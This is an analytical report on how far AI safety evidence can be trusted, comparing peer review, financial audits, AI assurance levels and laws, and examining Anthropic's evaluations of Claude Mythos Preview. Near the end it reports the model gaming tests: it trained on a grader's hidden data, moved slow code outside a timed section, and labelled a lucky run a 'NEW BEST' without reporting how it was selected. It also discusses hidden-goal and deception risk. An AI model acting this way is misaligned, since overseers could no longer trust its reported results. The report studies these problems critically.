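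METR signs and publishes its reviews, so readers can compare Anthropic's argument with METR's objections. Journal reviewers are usually anonymous, and readers rarely see their comments. But a journal editor can refuse to publish a paper until its authors fix a problem, while METR has no power to hold back Anthropic's report or the model it describes.

Readers also need to check a review's scope and timing. The May review covered a single section, so Anthropic couldn't fairly cite it as support for the rest of the report. It also appeared more than two months after the month in the report's title. A review that late may not influence the decision the report was written for, but it can still improve the next report.

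### What peer review checks

When researchers submit a paper, an editor or conference chair usually sends it to a few specialists. These reviewers consider whether the method could answer the question, whether the conclusions follow from the reported results, and whether the authors have overlooked earlier work or another explanation. Good reviewers catch many mistakes and often persuade authors to weaken a claim.

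Reviewers rarely rerun the experiments or check the raw data, and they can't assess a test that the authors never mention. This helps explain how journals could present 11 antidepressant trials as positive although the FDA had not judged them positive. The FDA had received the trial plans in advance, so it could see when a company had changed the main outcome, while journal reviewers often had only the manuscript.

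Review also doesn't guarantee good statistics. The benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues studied had all passed review at leading conferences, yet few used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Independent checks of alignment research seem to be rare even in published papers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers and found that none cited a replication, outside audit or outside red-team study of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations in some detail. The study was a small pilot, and Navaie did all the coding alone. It may also understate how much checking eventually happens, because papers can't cite later replications.

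### Whether review can keep pace with releases

Journal review often takes six months or more. METR published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra ten weeks later. If METR had sent the assessment to a journal first, OpenAI would probably have released a newer flagship model before the review finished.

Peer review is therefore too slow for most launch decisions, but it doesn't have to cover every launch. Reviewers could spend months on a method, including its tasks, scoring rules and human baseline, and evaluators could then use it on many models. For each new model, an outside body would only need to check that the developer had followed the method, which might take days. The expert panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose could do this for tests too sensitive to publish.

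Medicine and other fields already use a format called Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews the question and the method before the researchers collect data, and makes a preliminary decision on whether to publish. The researchers then have less reason to hide a disappointing result. Turner and colleagues report that more than 300 journals offer this option, though few of the major medical journals do.

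An AI evaluator could use a Registered Report to study whether scores on a virology test predict what novices can do in a laboratory. The study would take longer than a launch cycle, but its results could inform several later launches. It would need to include models of different strengths, because a test that works well on today's models may be too easy for next year's, as happened with METR's time horizon.

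## Audit standards: what an auditor's conclusion certifies

A financial auditor checks one company's accounts for one year and publishes a formal conclusion about them. Investors and banks rely on that conclusion without seeing most of the evidence behind it. The public is in a similar position with AI tests that are too dangerous to publish, so several laws and proposals now call for AI audits.

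### How a financial audit works

Suppose a furniture maker reports a profit of £10 million and £6 million of stock in its warehouses. These figures are claims by the company's management. The auditor judges them against criteria that neither she nor the company wrote. The criteria come from accounting standards, such as the international ones (IFRS) that listed companies in Europe use. For example, the standards don't let the company value a table at more than it expects to sell it for.

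The auditor then decides how large an error would be *material*, meaning that it could reasonably change a reader's decisions. A common starting point is 5% of pre-tax profit, or £500,000 here.

Auditing standards require an auditor to gather "sufficient appropriate" evidence. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it, and appropriate if it is relevant and reliable. An auditor of a furniture company might count the tables in two warehouses, match a sample of invoices to deliveries, and write to the company's bank to confirm its balance. A letter straight from the bank is more reliable than a copy the company hands her, because the company could have altered the copy.

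Auditors plan how much testing to do with a simple model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. The overall risk is the product of the three. Suppose an auditor wants an overall risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. She can then accept a detection risk of 12.5%. If she learns that the company's checks are worthless, control risk rises to 100%, and she has to do enough extra testing to halve detection risk to 6.25%. These percentages are professional judgements. Nobody has measured them the way researchers measured how often fingerprint examiners declare false matches.

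If the evidence supports the accounts, the auditor gives *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence, that they are free of material error. If she finds a limited problem, she qualifies her opinion, and if the accounts are misleading as a whole, she gives an adverse one. If she can't get enough evidence, she issues a disclaimer stating that she has no opinion. Formal disclaimers are unusual in AI testing, though METR came close when it refused to endorse any of its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

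For half-year accounts, a company may ask only for a review, which gives *limited assurance*. The auditor mostly asks questions and looks for odd figures. She words her conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to her attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. A careless reviewer could truthfully write the same sentence, so readers need to know how thorough the review was.

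### Why an audit opinion is not a research finding

An audit opinion is an applied evaluation of one company's accounts, not a test of a hypothesis about companies of its kind. The auditor judges the figures against an agreed accounting standard, and the same sales could produce a different profit under another standard. Outsiders can't repeat the audit because the auditor's working papers are confidential.

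People rely on an audit opinion largely because the auditor who signs it can be held accountable. She needs a licence, which a regulator can take away, and investors who lose money can sometimes sue her firm. The firm has to follow published procedures, and inspectors can open its files. This liability and inspection replace much of the open criticism that scientists face. A scientist who publishes an honest mistake rarely pays damages, but anyone with the skill and materials can try to show that the result is wrong.

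Inspection results suggest that this works imperfectly. The United States created an audit regulator, the PCAOB, after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in its 2023 inspections, the PCAOB found that the auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. The PCAOB deliberately picks many risky audits, and a poorly supported opinion may still be correct, so the figure doesn't measure how often auditors are wrong. It is still high for a licensed profession with detailed rules. AI evaluators have no comparable inspectors. Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation.

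A clean opinion also covers less than people often assume. A badly run company can get one if it reports its losses honestly.

### What Wirecard's auditors missed

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. The money was supposed to be in bank accounts in the Philippines. Its auditor, EY, had given it clean opinions for about a decade.

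According to press investigations, EY for several years accepted documents from Wirecard and a trustee as proof of large balances at a bank in Singapore, without asking the bank itself. The fraud collapsed when EY asked two Philippine banks for confirmation and learned that the documents were fake. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud involving several parties. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined the firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

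EY had plenty of documents when it audited Wirecard, but many came from people with a reason to lie. An AI evaluator who accepts a developer's word about which model was tested, or which training runs the developer has carried out, relies on the same kind of evidence. Developers may be far more honest than Wirecard was, but an auditor's conclusion is worth more if it doesn't depend on their honesty.

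### Fitting AI claims into an audit

Accountants also give assurance on things other than accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions, under an international standard called ISAE 3000. The AI-audit firm behind BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that this standard suits AI. (It sells such audits, so it would benefit if others agreed.)

ISAE 3000 separates five roles: the party responsible for the thing under examination, the party that measures it against criteria, the party that commissions the work, the practitioner who gives the formal conclusion, and the intended users who rely on that conclusion. One party can hold several roles. In the biology assessment of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was responsible for the model, did most of the measuring and decided what the results meant. SecureBio also tested the model, but its scores aren't a formal conclusion on whether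 OpenAI's claim was right.

The hardest requirement for AI assessments to meet is that the criteria be suitable. Among other things, suitable criteria give reasonably consistent results when different practitioners apply them to the same case. "Below the danger threshold" is a poor criterion by this standard, because the answer can depend on how the tester counts refusals, which harness she uses and which experts set the threshold.

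Narrower claims are much easier to certify. An auditor could establish whether the developer ran the tests it lists on the version it released, whether it followed its own scoring rules, and whether the right people approved the launch. With access to the developer's logs, she could also discover that it had run five tests and reported one. Journal reviewers and ordinary readers cannot find that out, so this check may be the most useful thing an audit could add to AI safety reporting today.

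### Four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much confidence an AI audit is meant to give.

| Level | Access | Trust in the company | Can detect | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Takes its statements largely at face value | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any concealment |
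| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with some access to model internals, samples of training logs, decision records and staff interviews | Assumes that samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Sloppy practice; favourable results picked from many; policies the company doesn't follow | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to every model, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Assumes that the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
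| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Allows for a company with ample resources that is trying to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The lower two levels are mainly for finding mistakes, and the higher two are also for finding fraud. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the verification of arms-control treaties and think the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

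The scope also widens at higher levels. At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system and can say little about the rest of the company. Even if she finds a public chatbot safe, the developer's staff may be using a more capable model internally with weaker safeguards. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of treating one part as if it were the whole.

The sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is worded negatively, like the conclusion of a limited-assurance review, and calls for the same caution. An audit at this level isn't expected to find abilities that take sophisticated elicitation, so a patient attacker might still uncover some that the auditors missed. The AAL-2 example is more informative about the company, because the auditors reran the company's capability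 evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure.

When the proposal came out in January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved, and Brundage and colleagues admit that some other professions wouldn't call work at that level an audit. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In their summary they describe AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, but in the main text they call AAL-3 only "very difficult". They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon.

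An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though these estimates are very uncertain. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small amounts for a company with billions in revenue, so the shortage of qualified auditors and developers' reluctance to give access are probably bigger obstacles than cost.

Audit practice has advanced unevenly since January. SecureBio had four days with Astra, less than the few weeks usual even for AAL-1. METR's employee-level access to Anthropic looks more like AAL-2 and in some respects goes further, but it still isn't AAL-3, which would require full access to every model, multiyear monitoring and authority to examine anything.

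Brundage and colleagues propose live certificates, which automatically lose their status after a material change to the model, its safeguards or the way people use it. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material. They also propose that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses without good reason to provide requested records, much as financial auditors modify their opinions when they can't get evidence.

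The levels mostly describe how sure an auditor can be that the company has told the truth. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and protect construct validity, but if nobody has done a validation study, even the access auditors get at AAL-4 can't make up for its absence.

The levels also need validation, because the "can detect" column lists only what experts expect audits to detect. Someone could test these expectations by planting problems, such as a hidden training run or a doctored log, in a cooperating company and counting how many the auditors found. The pilots that Brundage and colleagues recommend for AAL-3 and AAL-4 would be a good opportunity to do this.

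### Standards for tests and testers

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains the most detailed official requirements. It explains how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it promise that their model evaluations will have "high scientific and technical rigour", which consists of three things.

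| Requirement | Meaning | Ways to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are as accurate as possible in the test setting | Large enough samples, statistical tests, repeated runs, keeping test questions out of training data |
| External validity | Results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test | Documenting how varied the test setting is and how it differs from the real world |
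| Reproducibility | The same inputs, code and conditions give consistent results | Peer review, reruns by independent outsiders, secure release of materials to the EU's AI Office |

The first row would deal with many of the faults that reviewers have found in benchmarks. Under the third, a developer may keep dangerous questions from the public as long as the AI Office can check them. The second row is the weakest, because a developer could honestly list every way a written virology test differs from laboratory work without giving any more evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory.

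The code is stricter about elicitation. Testers have to bring out at least as much of a model's ability as the relevant attackers could, so trying a few simple prompts isn't enough. Testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged acceptable or an early search finds nobody suitable. The evaluators can't be financially dependent on the developer, and the developer can't store or analyse their test runs without permission.

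The code is voluntary, as CSET explains, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, but the duties behind it are law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties applied to new models from August 2025, and the Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models or order recalls began a year later. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well signatories meet the rigour requirement, because developers need to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where that helps to assess or reduce a risk.

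A RAND working paper, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), proposed nearly the same requirements before the code existed. It listed internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and also portability, which means that different organisations can easily run the same test on their own equipment. As an example of weak external validity, it cites Meta's test of whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests. Anyone who downloaded the model could cheaply remove its safeguards with further training, so the test provided little evidence about what people could do with Llama 3 after its release.

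Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how a company manages AI. A certified company has shown that it has policies for AI, people responsible for them, and a process for assessing risks and correcting problems. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the bodies that issue these certificates. Neither standard sets a pass mark for a model's abilities or requires particular tests to be checked, which is part of accrediting a testing laboratory. A company with the required processes could hold a valid certificate and still release a model that helps people make weapons.

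AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets requirements for evaluators. They must disclose their working conditions and any conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and their pay must not depend on the result. The standard doesn't ensure that they choose a good test.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives guidance on choosing and running tests. The network has ten members, including the EU, the United States, the UK, Japan and Kenya. Under the guide, evaluators first decide why they are testing, then define exactly what they want to measure, and then justify their choice of test as a measure of it. If software marks the answers, they should compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample. The guide also warns that evaluators who automate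 their marking may drift towards testing whatever a machine can easily score.

The guide recommends always using the same scoring rules to compare models, but it allows different prompts if the aim is to find out the best that each model can do. ARC Prize handles its two harnesses in a similar way.

The guide is sensible but narrow. It covers existing automated tests, mostly of capabilities, and leaves out agentic tests, red-teaming, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator who followed it could produce four sound scores for Astra and get no help in deciding whether Astra should count as High.

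In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a member of the network, asks evaluators to state what kind of use a test represents, because a result for typical users may not hold for skilled or malicious ones. According to the UK AI Security Institute, France's institute, also a member, recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which decision the result will inform.

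### Laws and promises about audits

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, with no votes against it in the House and five in the Senate. The governor signed it on 6 July, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027 and the annual audits become compulsory a year later.

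The audit requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from asking companies to document their safety processes to asking them to show that the processes work.

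What the auditors certify will depend on the criteria. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that auditors will check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. A developer that promised two easy tests and ran both could pass, while one that promised ten hard tests and ran nine could fail. Developers would in effect write the standards they are audited against, which may encourage them to promise less. Auditors could limit this problem by reading "material gaps" to include gaps in the framework itself, but the developers who hire them may prefer a narrower reading.

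Developers must publish a summary of each audit. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $3 million. Members of the public can't sue under it, so the threat of lawsuits, which helps keep financial auditors careful, will be weaker for AI safety auditors unless other laws allow such suits.

Legislators in California have considered going further by regulating auditors and standards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a bill, apparently SB 813, that would create an AI Standards and Safety Commission. The bill also provides for "advanced safety standards", which would describe what a system must achieve to go well beyond the legal minimum. If a public body wrote the criteria, an auditor would certify more than a company's compliance with its own promises. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI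 auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would make auditors easier to trace, but registration alone wouldn't show that they were competent.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. The auditors' conclusions could still be useful, but they would mean very little unless the companies publish the criteria the auditors applied, the access they had and the level of assurance they gave.

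The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists three uses for outside assessments: to confirm a company's findings, to make them more robust with independent methods, and to supply missing expertise. Only the first is much like an audit. An expert who helps a developer design a biology test does valuable work, but she shouldn't later certify the result.

### Evaluations used as standards

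Abdu and Jacobs (2026) raise a more basic objection in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*. They argue that companies and governments talk about AI evaluations as if they were standards, although nobody has agreed on them in the way that standards require.

A standard here means an agreed way to carry out a technical process, which experts in the subject have developed and a recognised body has usually approved. ISO, for example, has formal voting, rules for balanced representation and procedures for handling objections. In most industries, people agree on a standard first and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it. With AI, developers and researchers release the evaluations first, often without consulting anyone, and policymakers then treat the scores as if they settled what counts as safe.

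Abdu and Jacobs think this transfers authority to the wrong people. A developer that builds a test for child safety or election misinformation can present itself as an expert on those subjects when its expertise may only be in AI. Because there are so many tests and so little agreement about which to use, a company can choose the ones that suit it. Talk of standards can also delay regulation. Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI testing was far less developed than the testing of cars and aeroplanes, and called for more funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for postponing regulation and keeping technical experts at the centre of it.

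That reading of Amodei seems somewhat uncharitable, since AI testing was immature and he may simply have wanted it to improve. The essay also relies on selected statements and documents, so it can't show how often officials mistake a test for a standard. But the main point holds for danger thresholds, such as those OpenAI chose for Astra's biology tests. How much risk the public should accept isn't a technical question, and the people who would bear the risk had no vote on it.

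A representative committee could give a threshold legitimacy, but its agreement wouldn't show that the test works. Bitemark examiners also agreed with each other, and that didn't make their method valid. Abdu and Jacobs partly accept this. They don't think that making evaluations more like standards would fix them, and they acknowledge that powerful companies have often steered standard-setting to serve their own interests. They propose that standards should come before evaluations, and that experts on the harms and people affected by AI should help write both.

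A committee can decide that a model must not give novices meaningful help with a pathogen before researchers know how to test for it, and probably should. But it can't sensibly require a particular test or score until researchers have tried several and found one that works.

### The risk of fixing immature methods in rules

If lawmakers require a particular test too early, developers may have to keep using it after it stops being informative. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could do harm in a fast-changing field, because models improve in sudden jumps and test questions leak into training data. They propose that a group of independent researchers within the EU's institutions keep the standards up to date.

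The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ basic calculations to train it. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the code's safety chapter said they wrote it with about 5 to 15 developers in mind and warned that the threshold might soon stop serving its purpose. They want the AI Office to keep adding guidance as the technology changes.

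An exact rule for choosing tests would make auditors' conclusions more consistent, but they could then all certify the same bad test. The EU code avoids much of this risk by requiring qualities such as internal validity and leaving the choice of test open. However, this gives auditors less specific guidance. One auditor might accept 60 questions as a "large enough" sample while another might insist on 600, and both could defend their choice.

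A reasonable compromise is for the law to set lasting requirements, such as access for auditors, reporting of every test and a statement of uncertainty, and for named tests and scores to stay in guidance with an expiry date. To renew a test, its supporters would have to show that it still separates stronger models from weaker ones and predicts something outside the test.

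## How much a developer's own capability evaluation can prove

Most public evidence about a new AI model comes from the company that built it, usually before outsiders have had time to check it. Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of how much such evidence can prove, because Anthropic, its developer, published more than most developers do. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the general public, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected organisations could use it for cyber defence.

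### Three documents and a trial

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model's skills and behaviour in more than 240 pages. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, addresses the narrower question of whether the model might do serious harm on its own initiative inside an organisation that relies on it, for instance by tampering with safety research. The UK AI Security Institute published a separate evaluation of the model's hacking skills, in which the model completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts.

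*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work, which makes a useful comparison with a developer's own capability evaluation.

| Criterion | System card | Risk report | UK institute's evaluation | Novice trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Assess one model | Judge one kind of risk from one model | Find out what one model can do in a cyberattack | Find out whether AI help improves novices' laboratory work |
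| Method validation | Human comparisons for some tests; others too easy to be informative | Mostly judgement; Anthropic hasn't measured how well it screens training tasks | Ten attempts at a simulated network; link to real networks uncertain | Measures laboratory success directly, but few people succeeded |
| Independence | Anthropic, with some outside testers | Anthropic, with some outside reviewers | Government body that needs the developer's cooperation | Separate research group, partly funded by an industry body |
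| Reproducibility | Low, because few outsiders can use the model | Very low, because key passages are secret | Low, for the same reason as the system card | Code and plans are public, but a repeat would be expensive |
| Publication | Anthropic decides | Anthropic decides, and reviewers comment on what it removed | The institute published its own account | An advisory board that included two funders' representatives authorised it |
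| Formal audit conclusion | No | No | No | No |

Only the trial was meant as research. The other three are applied evaluations, and none comes with an assurance level that readers could use to judge how far to rely on it.

The claims in the system card vary so much in quality that a single grade would be misleading, and it makes more sense to judge each one separately. For one biology test, Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied unpublished data and graded the model's answers itself. It had already given the same challenge to 57 people in the field, and Mythos Preview's average over eight attempts was in the top quarter of their scores but below the best. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic relies partly on a survey of 18 of its own staff.

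### A sponsored trial of laboratory novices

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

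The participants received no instruction beyond safety rules and some training in using AI. They got a goal, a stocked laboratory and an inventory that included irrelevant chemicals, and had to work out the rest. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI help (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks.

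The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for AI developers, helped pay for this study, along with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Employees of six AI companies helped design and run it. These companies presumably hoped to hear that their products don't help novices make viruses, and the headline result is close to that. In medicine, a result that suits a study's backers is a reason to examine the study more closely.

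The trial is good scientific evidence, mainly because readers don't have to take much on trust. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants started work, and registered the analysis plan before the analysts knew who had been in which group. The people who judged the samples didn't know either. Because of the registrations, outsiders can see what the team later changed. It switched statistical tests because so few people had succeeded, and it lowered the success threshold from 100 billion to 20 billion copies of the virus per millilitre. It made both changes before unblinding, so it couldn't easily have chosen them to suit the result.

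The paper also contains findings that the sponsors might have preferred to leave out. For 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group. The AI group also did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3% of the other group, although that difference could be due to chance (*P* = 0.059).

The funders' role in publication is more awkward. Two of the advisory board's ten members represented funders, and the board authorised the paper. If the board could have refused, the funders had some influence over whether the public saw the result. But the team had registered the trial, so outsiders could have noticed if the result was never published.

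A bigger weakness is the trial's low statistical power. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had also expected far more people to succeed than did. Actual rates were near 6%, so the data are consistent with AI help cutting success to a quarter, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer that cited it as proof that AI doesn't help novices would be claiming far more than the trial showed.

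Hong and colleagues don't make that claim. They warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and more skilled users might do better. (In the AI group, 40% of participants never showed a model a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.)

The trial's most useful result for developers may be which tasks were hard. OpenAI's biology tests rest on the hypothesis that novices lack troubleshooting skill and tacit knowledge. Growing cells was expected to require a lot of tacit knowledge, but more than half of the people without AI managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder than expected, and the models often suggested the wrong sequences and chemicals for it. This is only one trial with 2025 models, but it suggests that a written test of laboratory know-how may not measure what holds novices back.

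### Presence and absence

One documented success can show that a capability exists. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. If the software's maintainers run one of these attacks and it works, they hardly need to know which prompts Anthropic used or how many attempts failed.

A success is evidence of capability only if it is genuine. In one test, Mythos Preview was supposed to build a forecasting model, but it found the grader's hidden data and trained on that. In another, which measured how fast some code ran, it moved the slow part outside the timed section. Anthropic noticed and excluded the affected runs. The company also followed up several early staff reports that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some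 cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Even a genuine success, if there is only one, doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

A failed test is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the testers would probably have brought out the capability had it been there. The system card includes an example from a task in which models speed up a piece of software. With its standard harness, Anthropic got a 190-fold speed-up from its older model Claude Opus 4.6, just short of the 200-fold mark that the company equates with eight hours of human work. With an experimental harness, the same model reached 427-fold, well past the 300-fold mark for 40 hours.

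Anthropic put serious effort into elicitation for its biology tests. It used a version of Mythos Preview without the usual safeguards, gave it search tools, and improved the prompts for automated tests after studying failures. In one trial, 12 biologists with PhD-level training used the model to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any of which would ruin the procedure. The protocols averaged 4.3 of these errors, and Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

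To check whether the biologists had simply used the model badly, Anthropic had it write five protocols by itself with more tools. Those averaged 4.0 critical errors, which makes weak elicitation a less likely explanation, although five runs can't rule it out. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors, while people using its predecessor, who had an extra day, averaged 5.6. That gap may mean little, because the groups had only about ten people each and worked under different conditions.

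In an outside test of AI research skills, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers were short of time and described the result as a lower bound. The result therefore shows real research ability, but it is very weak evidence that Mythos Preview could not have found the fifth insight.

#### The threshold for automated research

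Anthropic claims that Mythos Preview can't speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Of the company's claims that the model lacks a capability, this is the hardest to prove. Anthropic's older research tasks can no longer support it, because the model beats top human performance on them. The company's index of overall capability showed progress speeding up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the company split the timeline.

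Most of that range is at or above the doubling the threshold describes, so the reassuring conclusion depends on why progress sped up. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved but says the details are too sensitive to publish. It also argues that any AI help behind the faster progress came from earlier models, and that no one has yet observed Mythos Preview's own contribution to later models.

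Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimates that this speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. The estimate is plausible, but someone who disagreed about how much computing power limits research could reach a different one from the same survey. Anthropic holds the conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model", and that caution seems right.

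#### Hidden goals

In the risk report, Anthropic makes a different kind of argument from absence. It says its earlier models were too poor at deception to hide dangerous goals through months of heavy use, so such goals would probably have shown up. None did, and Anthropic developed Mythos Preview in a broadly similar way. The company gives this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview is a bigger advance on its predecessor than earlier releases were. A lack of warning signs is weaker evidence of safety when a model is better at hiding its goals.

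In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In the system card for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it changed its rating to "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The later rating covers newer models, so it doesn't prove that the April rating was wrong, but it shows how much such a rating can depend on incidents that nobody has discovered yet.

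### How selective reporting weakens a reassuring result

Suppose a test gives a reassuring result 95% of the time if a model is safe, and 20% of the time if it is dangerous. These numbers are invented, and the 20% stands for everything that could make testers miss a danger, including weak prompts. A reader who starts with even odds and then sees a reassuring result should update as follows:

chance that the model is safe = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%

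Now suppose the developer can run the test with three independent set-ups, perhaps with different prompts and tools, and publish only the most reassuring result. A safe model will almost certainly produce at least one reassuring result. A dangerous model will do so with probability 1 − 0.80³, or about 49%. The same published result now supports much less:

chance that the model is safe = 0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.488) ≈ 67%

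| What the reader learns | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| The developer ran one test, and it was reassuring | 83% |
| The most reassuring of three tests was reassuring | 67% |
| The most reassuring of ten tests was reassuring | 53% |
| All three tests were reassuring | 99% |
| One test was reassuring and two were alarming | 2% |

With ten set-ups, a reassuring result only slightly changes the estimate of a reader who started at even odds. A developer that published only its best result could be in the situation described by either of the last two rows, so the difference between them shows what full reporting would add.

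Real set-ups usually share questions and software, so their results tend to agree. If they always agreed, choosing among them would make no difference and the figure would stay at 83%. This tendency to agree also makes three reassuring results from similar set-ups weaker evidence than the table suggests. A low score is more reassuring when the developer reports the highest of several capability scores, as Anthropic does for saved versions of Mythos Preview on its automated biology tests.

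Better elicitation helps too. If testers could cut the chance of missing a dangerous capability from 20% to 5%, a single reassuring result would raise the probability that the model lacks it from 50% to 95%. Nobody knows the miss rate for most real tests, but researchers could estimate it by training a model to hide a skill and counting how often testers fail to find it.

The novice trial gives real numbers for a similar calculation. If AI help doubled the odds of success, the trial would still have missed it about 64% of the time. Someone who gave even odds to "no effect" and "doubled odds" should therefore be only about 60% sure of no effect after a non-significant result. For a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the figure is about 78%. (This uses only whether the result was significant. The full data contain more information.)

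Selection can bias even an honest developer's evaluation. In Anthropic's staff survey, one of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its harness. Anthropic suspected that talking to them would have lowered these numbers, as it had with the previous model. The company also acknowledges that it followed up mainly on claims that the model had done something impressive, which introduces some selection bias. If it had examined unimpressive cases as closely, it might have found contributions that the staff had overlooked.

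AI models can also report the best of many runs as if it were an improvement. When a user asked Mythos Preview to make some code faster, it finished the work and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code. The typical time was about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded a lucky run of 7.473 microseconds as a "NEW BEST". As developers hand more evaluation work to AI agents, someone will need to check how many runs each reported score was chosen from.

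### Findings against the developer's interest

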